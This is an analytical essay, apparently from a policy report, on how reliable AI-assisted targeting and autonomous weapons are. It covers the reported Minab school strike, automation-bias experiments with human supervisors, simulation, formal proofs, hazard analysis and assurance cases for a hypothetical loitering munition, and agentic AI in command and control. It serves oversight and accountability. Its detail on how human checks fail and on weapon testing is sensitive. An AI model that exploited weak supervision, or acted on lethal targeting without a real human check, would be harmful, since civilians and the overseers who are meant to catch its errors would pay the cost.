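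On the first day of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. By mid-October the Pentagon still had not released its investigation, and advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows the findings only through officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously.

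Those accounts agree that outdated data was the main cause. The New York Times (2026) reported from the preliminary findings that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from old data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database. The building then went through several reviews without anyone updating the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

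Investigators also reportedly found that over-reliance on AI contributed. Some Central Command staff counted on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also mentioned cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time for checks. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had not been detecting them well, if at all.

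Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, at least some of the staff went ahead despite being warned, but investigators have not publicly confirmed it.

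Nothing published establishes that software put the school on the target list or decided to attack it, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out. The false classification predated the campaign by years. Accounts differ on how much Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. The Decoder cites reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while a source close to the company told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that it did not draw up target lists.

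As far as has been reported, the missiles hit the location officers had chosen, so the strike would count as a success if reliability were measured only by hit rate. An error rate could also be misleading, because it doesn't reflect how many people each error kills. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first 1,000, the error rate would have been 0.1%, even though that one error killed more than 150 people. The true rate is unknown. A UN-backed fact-finding mission examined this strike and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and found reasonable grounds to believe that both were war crimes.

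Longer records of AI-assisted targeting are scarce. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed US strikes in Somalia from Maven's early years and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians. Reported harm rose, but the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the comparison can't isolate the software's effect.

### Why combat figures mislead

A drone that disappears usually leaves no record of why. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 to jamming and gets video of an attack from the other 50, of which 35 hit. The hit rate is 70% of the recorded attacks but 35% of the drones launched. The unit also cannot tell how many of the missing 50 locked onto something else after losing their link.

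Crews also choose when to use guidance. Michael found that the target had to stand out clearly from its background, and recommended guidance for cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Suppose guided and hand-flown drones are equally good, and both hit 80% of easy targets and 30% of hard ones. If crews use guidance on nine easy targets for every hard one, and fly by hand against nine hard targets for every easy one, guided drones will hit 75% of their targets and hand-flown ones 35%, even though the software contributes nothing to the difference. Guidance probably does improve the hit rate, given how it works against jammers, but none of the published figures separates that gain from the effect of target choice.

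Manufacturers and armies publish their successes. RSIS cites analysts' assessment of 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones of the Hornet's class. Ukraine used more than 3,000 Hornets a month that summer. The two figures cover different months and sets of targets, so their ratio is not a hit rate, but it suggests that outsiders can examine only a small part of the fighting.

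False engagements are the hardest events to count. The drone's video ends at the moment of impact, often behind enemy lines, and the crew sees what it expected to see. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot credits AI guidance with a hit at about 20 km on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. If it was a decoy or a tractor, the strike may still have been recorded as a success. The Minab strike became known because the victims were schoolchildren and reporters could check satellite images, but nobody is likely to investigate the destruction of a single van in occupied Ukraine.

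The enemy's methods also change between samples, and pooling the samples hides the change. If the FP-1 had flown 1,000 missions with a 70% success rate and then 1,000 with a 10% rate, its overall rate would be 40%, which was not its rate in either period. Pooling more data would not correct this. The most recent 100 missions are a better guide to the next 100 than the whole record, though they give a much less precise estimate.

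### Project Agincourt and learning from use

Combat has a great advantage over every other source of evidence because the enemy is real and trying as hard as they can. Use in Ukraine showed Skydio what Russian jammers did to its X2 drone more convincingly than any test range could have. Ukrainian engineers now train their software on a mix of nets, decoys and weather that no planner could have guessed. An army that waited for clean statistics before learning from combat use would learn lessons that were already out of date.

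The Pentagon has adopted this reasoning as policy. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October, according to MeriTalk. They added that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

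The project is supposed to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. Under a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the president is to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January. The memo describes the command's mission as building affordable unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used to destroy them. A bill in the Senate would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, National Law Review reports. That command would have the same conflict of interest as the joint task force, which both tests and deploys drones.

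Dropping drones that perform badly in combat is sound policy, and much better than buying on the basis of manufacturers' claims. West and Strasiser are also right that commanders in the Pacific and in Europe should be able to choose different systems, because a success rate over Ukrainian fields is a poor guide to how a drone will perform over open sea.

However, an army that picks the drone model with the best combat score will probably overestimate its reliability. If ten models each hit exactly half the time and each is used 20 times, the best score will average about 67% by luck alone. The winner's score will probably drop once the army has bought thousands. Buyers can guard against this by trying the winner again on new missions before ordering it in large numbers.

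Combat scores also depend on what crews can see. A drone that attacks everything resembling a lorry will collect more confirmed hits than one that holds fire when its software has low confidence in the target, and it will win the contract if nobody examines the wreckage. To prevent this, the project would have to log every launch before the result is known, count missing drones as failures until someone shows otherwise, and have people outside the unit investigate a random sample of strikes. These investigations are expensive and often impossible behind enemy lines. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who wants faster adoption, argues for modernising testing and oversight instead of drastically cutting them, partly because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust.

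## Experiments on human supervisors: how often people catch the machine's errors

In the Iran campaign, officers decided which targets to attack, and the school in Minab was still among them. Armed forces often count a person who can veto an attack as a safeguard. The protection that person provides depends on how many of the machine's errors they catch, which researchers have begun to measure.

### The arithmetic of a human check

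Suppose a recognition program errs in 1 of 100 cases, and a person checking its output catches 90% of the errors. If the person's mistakes are independent of the program's, an error gets through in 1 of 1,000 cases (0.01 × 0.1).

The program and the person are unlikely to make mistakes independently, because distance, poor light and camouflage make a vehicle harder for both to recognise. If the program errs in 1% of cases, and these are hard cases where the person catches only 30% of the errors, 7 errors in 1,000 cases get through. Testers who had measured a 90% catch rate on easy pictures would expect only 1 in 1,000.

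### How often people accept wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

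People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew a little about AI changed most often (about 25% of the time), compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as automation bias among people with a little knowledge. But a change towards correct advice is an improvement, so the rate of changing does not measure how many errors people caught. Participants also had little reason to prefer their own answers, since they averaged only 53% correct in practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would give 50%.

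In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in about 8% of cases, compared with about 18% for the civilians.

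The 92% figure overstates the share of the AI's errors that cadets caught, because when a cadet's first answer was already wrong, the wrong advice confirmed it and gave the cadet no reason to switch. During practice, cadets had answered 77% correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the timed rounds were equally accurate, cadets would have caught about 69% of the AI's errors and civilians about 34%. Most of that difference would come from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft, and less from their resistance to bad advice.

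People defer much more when they cannot check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation of drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random, and participants had unlimited time to answer.

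When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online, even though they knew from the robot's introduction that it could be wrong. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

The experiment tested memory more than target recognition, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of military procedure. But the participants' position was similar to that of a supervisor who sees a computer's conclusion but not the evidence for it, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

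### How often people reject good advice

People can also under-trust a machine, rejecting its output when they should accept it. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, measured both over-trust and under-trust in 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images in four sessions of up to three hours each while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three of the sessions, a program circled possible targets and made errors at rates similar to those of equipment now in service.

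Rested operators rejected 73% of the program's false circles, and tired ones rejected 77–79%. Operators also wrongly rejected 22% of its correct circles when rested and 17–19% when tired.

Suppose a more accurate program proposes 10,000 attacks, of which 100 are wrong, and its supervisors behave like the operators in the final session. They would stop 77 wrong attacks and let 23 through, but they would also reject about 1,900 correct proposals, or about 25 for every error they caught. If errors were that rare, supervisors would probably reject fewer correct proposals, but they might also catch fewer errors.

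Operators varied widely in how often they rejected correct circles, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points in the final session. Chance explains part of this variation, because each session contained only five targets of the main type. Even so, how well a human check protects against errors may depend heavily on who is on duty. Kania (2018) makes this point about Petrov in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, noting that another officer might have believed the warning system in 1983.

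A study described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found under-trust rather than automation bias. Participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from an AI system than from human intelligence officers, especially when the strikes would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Kahn and colleagues report a much higher figure, with both cadets and civilians rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials with AI advice. But the advice was correct in only about half of those trials, so the figure would mean that participants rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice. The count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who kept it, so it is weak evidence of under-trust.

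### Training, time, explanations and confidence

The cadets did better than the civilians, but this can't be credited to their training alone, because they were also better at the task and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and fell less, but still substantially, among very experienced ones, from 82% to 46%.

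A simple warning helped much less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified images of cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, people who received the advice misclassified 35% without a warning and 32% when the researchers had warned them that the AI could err. People working alone misclassified 4% of the same images.

**Accuracy of the machine.** Supervisors can become worse at catching errors when a machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If engineers reduced a program's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, but its supervisor became less alert and caught 50% of the errors instead of 90%, the rate of uncaught errors would stay at 1 in 1,000.

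None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure on how often supervisors catch errors. Horowitz and Kahn found that people followed the AI's advice slightly more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, but difficulty there depended on hidden features of the aircraft as well as time. Participants in the drone-strike simulation had unlimited time and still deferred to the machine in most cases. Extra time helps only if the supervisor has something else to check or someone to ask.

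The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The radiologists' results are a reason not to conclude that professionals are immune. Another review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs make people verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

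**Displayed confidence.** The aircraft experiments told participants whether the aid had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested, but did not show a confidence score for each target. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid was described as well tested. Both kinds of aid were right or wrong at random in the experiment, so the description gave no reason to trust one more than the other. Crews can make the same mistake if their weapon tested well in conditions unlike their own. A confidence score can also mislead, as with the network that identified a combine harvester as a tank with 98% confidence.

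### Approving each attack, vetoing and setting limits

Supervisors can approve each attack before it happens (often called being "in the loop"), or watch the machine and stop attacks it starts (being "on the loop"). They can also set limits in advance, such as an area, a time or a type of target, and then let the weapon work alone.

| Form of supervision | If the person does nothing | Errors the person can catch | Errors that get through |
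|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | No attack | A proposed target that looks wrong | A better target or explanation that the software never displayed |
| Supervising with a veto | The attack goes ahead | An error noticed in time, or repeats of an earlier one | Fast errors, and any after the radio link fails |
| Setting limits in advance | The weapon attacks within the limits | Attacks outside the limits, if the weapon obeys them | Wrong targets inside the limits |

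Human approval offers the most protection against a false engagement, but only if the screen shows enough information to reveal the error. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software displays one "best" target and filters out the alternatives before anyone sees them. Even a careful officer might see a vehicle labelled as a missile launcher and have no way to learn from the screen that the software had nearly labelled it a water tanker.

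The difference between approval and a veto is greatest when the supervisor is overloaded. Suppose each drone proposes an attack every five minutes, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check a proposal. Checking the proposals from ten drones takes 40 seconds of every minute. Twenty drones would need 80 seconds of checking per minute, so at least a quarter of their proposals would go unchecked. The force loses those attacks if each one needs approval, but they go ahead if the supervisor has only a veto.

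At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Armed forces could test this by inserting known errors during exercises and counting how many of the errors supervisors catch at different workloads.

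When a drone has no link to its operator, only limits set in advance can constrain it. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's claim, reported in June 2026, that ten drones without a communications link had found and attacked Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Nobody can tell from the parts alone whether its software chose the target or followed a preset route, but if it had no antenna, nobody could have called it off.

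### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine manual on joint targeting, the process by which US forces decide what to fire at. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It also refers to a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The quoted phrase does not specify whether the person monitoring could stop an action in time, or at all.

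In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the manual, because the official was describing the present and the manual was describing a possible future. But by the manual's definition, a person would no longer be in the loop once AI started attacks. The official's assurance would then be true only if those attacks did not count as "critical".

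The manual also tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. If the experiment with cell images is any guide, such a warning will achieve little unless crews also have the time and independent information to check the output.

Some targeting experts hope software will also check people's work. It could, for example, compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for an officer to review. Such a check might have caught the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, because it would have used a separate source.

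### Machines and tired soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired and frightened and also shoot the wrong people. A machine does not need sleep, and an army can program it to hold fire even at the risk of being destroyed. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger recalls a platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, but Ramos uses the experience to argue for human judgment.

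The experimental evidence for the argument is limited. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a study of military personnel, participants shot friendly figures more often when the images were unclear. The threat of an electric shock, which is a poor substitute for being under fire, made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but no less accurately.

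The sonar operators found 78% of the main targets with the program's help after a night awake, and 79% when rested, with or without the program. Smith and colleagues did not test tired operators without the program, so the results don't show whether it makes up for fatigue. Because the program's own error rates are secret, outsiders cannot work out whether it would have done better alone.

A proper test would show the same scenes to rested soldiers, tired soldiers, the machine alone, and tired soldiers supervising the machine. The scenes would need to include a realistic share of civilians, and the soldiers playing the enemy would need to be free to adapt their tricks to each group. Testers would count missed targets as well as false engagements.

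A test comparing how often soldiers and the machine wrongly attack non-targets would have to be large. If soldiers attack 2% of the non-targets they meet and the machine attacks 1%, testers need about 2,300 encounters each for the soldiers and the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty soldiers could supply their share by completing 46 encounters each in a simulator, although the testers would need more soldiers if a few people made most of the errors.

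Combat records could add realism, but investigators would have to agree on whether a person or the machine was responsible for each error. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the Minab strike a human error because it apparently began with faulty historical data. Blaming people for all data errors while crediting the software with all correct identifications would overstate the machine's reliability.

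The number of false engagements depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. If a machine makes half as many errors per attack as soldiers do, but its speed leads commanders to order four times as many attacks, it will cause twice as many false engagements.

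## Analysis before fielding: simulation, proof, hazard analysis and the assurance case

An exercise with real weapons and soldiers can cover a few hundred situations at most. Before an army fields a weapon, engineers can simulate many more, prove some properties of its software, and analyse how its parts and crew could together cause harm. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing describes 29 methods for autonomous systems. The methods are advisory, so a programme can omit any of them.

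### Simulation

A drone simulator models the aircraft, its sensors, the terrain, the weather, and the people and vehicles in the scene. The department recommends running the drone's actual software in the simulator when practical, so that tests can also reveal faults in the software. Engineers can simulate scenes that would be unsafe to stage on a range, such as people queuing for a bus beside a tank.

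Simulation can also be fast. If each computer runs a 30-minute mission 100 times faster than real time, 50 computers can complete 10,000 missions an hour. But the department warns that some decision software may run properly only in real time, in which case the same computers would complete 100 an hour.

Simulated missions are evidence about the real weapon only if the simulator resembles reality, so testers validate it against live flights. Suppose a simulator predicts that a drone will hit its target on 90% of flights, and it hits on 24 of 30 live flights. The true rate could be from about 61% to 92%, so 30 flights are too few to tell whether the prediction is right. Testers would need about 140 flights to measure the rate to within 5 percentage points.

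Averages can match even when the simulator is badly wrong, so the department recommends comparing the variability as well. Suppose tanks average a recognition score of 0.80 both in the simulator and on the range, and the drone attacks anything that scores above 0.60. The simulated drone almost never overlooks a tank if the scores in the simulator have a standard deviation of 0.02, but the real drone overlooks about 2% of them if the standard deviation on the range is 0.10.

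Testers most want to simulate the situations they can't stage, but they have no live results from those situations to check the simulation against. A simulator that matches summer flights over a desert may still model fog over a port incorrectly. Engineers can check some parts separately, for example by comparing simulated fog with photographs of real fog from the same camera, but they may miss faults that arise when the parts interact. The department is therefore right to use simulation to complement live testing, not to replace it.

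The department prefers government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated tools so that programmes don't each build their own. Sharing would save money and make results easier to compare, but it could also lead to common-cause failures. If the shared simulator renders camouflage nets badly, every weapon tested on it could have the same hidden weakness.

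### Mixing real and simulated parts

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated elements in one exercise. Live elements are real people using real equipment, virtual elements are real people using simulated equipment, and constructive elements are simulated people using simulated equipment.

A real drone could fly over an empty range, supervised by a real crew, while a computer adds 1,000 civilian vehicles to the images sent to the drone's software. If the drone dived towards a simulated bus, testers could record a false engagement without anyone being hurt. This partly makes up for the absence of civilians on ranges. But because the computer draws the buses, the test provides better evidence about the crew, the radio and the flight software than about how well the drone recognises real vehicles.

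The department suggests starting with mostly constructive elements and adding real equipment as the weapon matures. Engineers can also try the software on other aircraft first. One sequence in the guidebook goes from simulated physics to a small drone called the TigerShark, then the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and finally the intended aircraft. CNAS wants test safety policies to reflect the different risk to human life when nobody is on board, which could make live tests more efficient.

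### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes many runs on easy situations. Boundary testing uses a search program to look for the conditions at which success turns into failure. Suppose a recogniser identifies a tank when a net covers 20% of it and misses it at 60%. The program tries 40%, then keeps halving the range in which the result changes. Six runs locate the boundary to within 1 percentage point, whereas trying every percentage point would take about 40.

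When several conditions vary, the program can trace the boundary as a line or surface. Commanders might learn that the recogniser works with up to 35% net coverage at noon but only 15% at dusk, which is more useful than an average. Testers still need some random runs to estimate a failure rate and to find isolated weaknesses far from the boundary, such as one particular paint pattern, which the search can miss.

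In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to deceive, jam or hack the weapon. The department recommends repeating these attacks as the team learns more about the system, and working out the consequences of each successful one. It acknowledges that the team's assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. A report that the team failed therefore means little unless it states the team's skills, time and access.

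Many of the available methods come from industries that face no such enemy. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose adapting methods proven in cars, factories and power grids. Armed forces buy platforms over decades but need to update their software within days or hours. The white paper's timetable puts adversarial testing in 2026–2027 and a demonstration of incremental certification in 2027–2029, so an army that updates its drones every week can't yet rely on incremental certification.

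### What engineers can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every case covered by a model of it. In model checking, a program examines every state the system can be in and every step between states. Suppose a drone's controller has five modes: launch, transit, search, attack and return. The drone can also be armed or unarmed, inside or outside its permitted area, with its radio link up or down, and with or without a recorded abort signal. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 states, which a computer can check almost instantly.

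The engineers ask whether the drone can attack after receiving an abort signal. The checker might find that it can if a brief power loss restarts the controller after the signal arrives, because the restart erases the record of the signal. Testers would be unlikely to come across that sequence by chance. The engineers can then move the record to permanent memory and run the checker again to confirm that no sequence in the model leads to an attack after an abort signal.

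A proof about a weapon's software can be relied on in the field only if its assumptions about the outside world are true. For example, engineers may prove that a drone's code blocks every attack when the drone's estimated position is outside its permitted area. The proof remains mathematically correct if a spoofer shifts that estimate by 10 km, but the drone can then attack in the wrong town.

A learned recogniser is much harder to verify, because nobody can write down exactly what it should do. An engineer can define "outside the area" with coordinates but can't define "bus" with a formula over a million pixel values. Researchers can prove narrower properties, for instance that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% will not alter the label of one particular image. Such a proof doesn't cover other images or larger changes to the scene, such as a tarpaulin over the vehicle.

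The department also recommends code isolation, in which developers keep safety-critical code separate so that testers can check changes to the rest quickly. This would help a force that updates its drones often, provided that it classifies the recogniser as critical. Developers will probably want to change the recogniser most often, but its errors cause false engagements.

### Hazards without a broken part

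System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as civilian deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could cause harm, and then they look for possible reasons. With a drone's abort command, they might find these cases:

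| How the command can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The video lags by 20 seconds, so the crew does not see a bus arrive |
| Someone gives it at the wrong moment | The crew calls off an attack on a launcher that is about to fire at a town |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The crew sends it when the drone is already in its final dive |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The drone breaks off, resumes its search and attacks the same bus |

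STPA can expose the kind of danger that led to the US Navy F/A-18 being shot down in 2003. When ordered to make ready, the launcher responded as its designers intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed the problem. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't support a claim about how often a weapon will fail. It mainly helps testers decide which situations to stage and designers decide which commands to change.

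### Certifying one task at a time

Officials can also approve a weapon for particular tasks under particular conditions. A drone might first be approved to locate radars at sea, then to attack them there, and only later to attack them over land.

This approach, task-based certification, matches the evidence to the claim. If testers divide 300 trials equally among ten tasks and see no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence only that the drone fails at each task less than about 10% of the time, whereas 300 trials of one task without a failure would support a claim of below 1% for that task. But a drone that searches well and evades missiles well may still fail when it has to do both, so testers need trials that combine tasks. Commanders also have to keep to the approved tasks, which is difficult in a war if the drone is the only weapon available.

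### An assurance case for an invented munition

Each of these methods supports only part of a claim about the whole weapon. An assurance case is a written argument that breaks such a claim into sub-claims and links each to its evidence. The department recommends assurance cases for organising test results, simulations and proofs. For systems with learned components, it refers readers to a procedure called AMLAS.

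A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. In a hypothetical example, a crew of two sets the munition's search area and launches it. The munition looks for two types of tracked howitzer and attacks the first one it finds, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The top-level claim in its assurance case is that it makes no more than 2 false engagements per 1,000 missions within its operational design domain.

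The domain covers flights of up to 30 minutes over open farmland, in daylight without fog or snow, with one specified software version. The search area can measure up to 5 by 5 km, and a reconnaissance flight in the previous half hour must have found no more than 20 other vehicles in it.

The engineers divide the 2 false engagements among their possible causes.

| Sub-claim | Allowance per 1,000 missions | Evidence | Main assumption |
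|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the munition attacks fewer than 1 in 20,000 of the other vehicles it meets | 1 | No attacks on 60,000 simulated vehicles or 400 real ones | Simulated vehicles resemble real ones |
| Navigation: it leaves its area on fewer than 1% of missions | 0.5 | 300 flights under jamming and spoofing, none outside the area; a proof that the code blocks attacks when the estimated position is outside | At most 1 in 20 stray munitions attacks something |
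| Crew: the crew sets the wrong area on fewer than 0.5% of missions | 0.5 | Tired crews planned 600 missions and corrected every error before launch | At most 1 in 10 wrong areas leads to a false engagement |
| Abort: the munition obeys at least 99% of the abort signals it receives | None | Model checking; 299 signals, all obeyed | The signal arrives |

If the system encounters 20 vehicles per mission and its recognition error rate is 1 in 20,000 per vehicle, it will make 1 false engagement per 1,000 missions. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that error rate per vehicle requires testing 60,000 vehicles without an error. The engineers assume that an abort can only reduce the total, so they include no allowance for aborts.

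Each of the first three sub-claims behind the total has 95% confidence, so the engineers can guarantee only 85% confidence that all three are true. To reach 95% overall, each would need about 98.3%, which raises the number of vehicles required from 60,000 to about 82,000.

Recognition is the weakest part of the case. The results from the 400 real vehicles alone show only that the munition attacks fewer than about 0.75% of non-targets. With 20 vehicles in the area, there could still be as many as 150 false engagements per 1,000 missions, which is 150 times the allowance. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the simulator. If its 60,000 scenes show the same 150 computer models from different angles, the effective sample size may be closer to 150 than to 60,000.

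The engineers could photograph more kinds of vehicle or narrow the domain. If they allowed only areas with up to two other vehicles, the evidence from real vehicles would support a limit of 15 false engagements per 1,000 missions instead of 150. That is still too many, but the improvement would require no new tests. The full assurance case would also need a claim about how often the munition hits howitzers.

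### The search for counter-evidence

The main criticism of assurance cases is that their authors usually want the system to pass. Leveson has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Engineers who drew up a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft between 2001 and 2005 missed a fire hazard, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

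The department advises authors to list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one. Independent reviewers are more likely than the authors to find the awkward ones. A reviewer of the munition's case might ask what happens if civilians enter the area after launch. If the crew wants to abort 30 missions in 1,000 for this reason, and the enemy jams the link on half of them, the munition continues against the crew's wishes on 15 missions. Some of these would do no harm, but the authors' table has no line for any of the 15.

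The engineers could make the munition crash harmlessly after five minutes without a link, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. The assurance case can't resolve this trade-off, but it does show it to the commander who has to make the choice.

An army can also test its reviewers by planting flaws in an assurance case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find eight along with 12 genuine flaws. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the genuine ones, the case probably had about 15 genuine flaws, about three of which the reviewers missed.

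Reviewers also need expertise and information. CNAS recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI that raises new assurance problems, because users and testers may otherwise be unaware of this "hidden AI". It proposes placing operators with developers early, when changes are cheap, and having programme offices discuss performance measures with testers and operators throughout development. It also suggests sharing case studies so that testers can build the kind of institutional knowledge they already have about crewed aircraft. CNAS made these sensible proposals in March 2025. Two months later the defence secretary ordered cuts to the operational testing office, so experienced reviewers may now be harder to find.

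### AI agents in command and control

Assurance cases are harder to write for systems that change during use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and can retain information between tasks. Agent Network supports decisions and is not a weapon, but the Minab strike showed how much harm can follow when officers act on a wrong target entry.

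*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Agents weaken all eight. For instance, testers usually assume that they can put limits on a system's possible behaviour, that repeated trials are comparable, and that the system they tested is the one in use. An agent with a memory can make the last assumption false without a software update. After a month of reading an enemy's false reports, it may behave differently from the agent that testers approved.

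Errors also build up over a series of steps. If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because one wrong step can determine what information the agent sees next.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices can't support broad claims about a whole agentic system. They think the methods could support narrower claims if they mature, such as claims about a bounded mission, limits that software enforces, or measured variation between runs. Where evidence is missing, they recommend setting conditions under which an approval expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They did not assess whether people can supervise such agents, although the Pentagon has promised oversight for Agent Network. They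 reviewed methods and did not test a working system, so their work can't show how often agents fail.

### Legal reviews and British rules

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend heavily on test results. If nobody knows how often a munition attacks civilian vehicles, a lawyer can hardly judge whether a crew could direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

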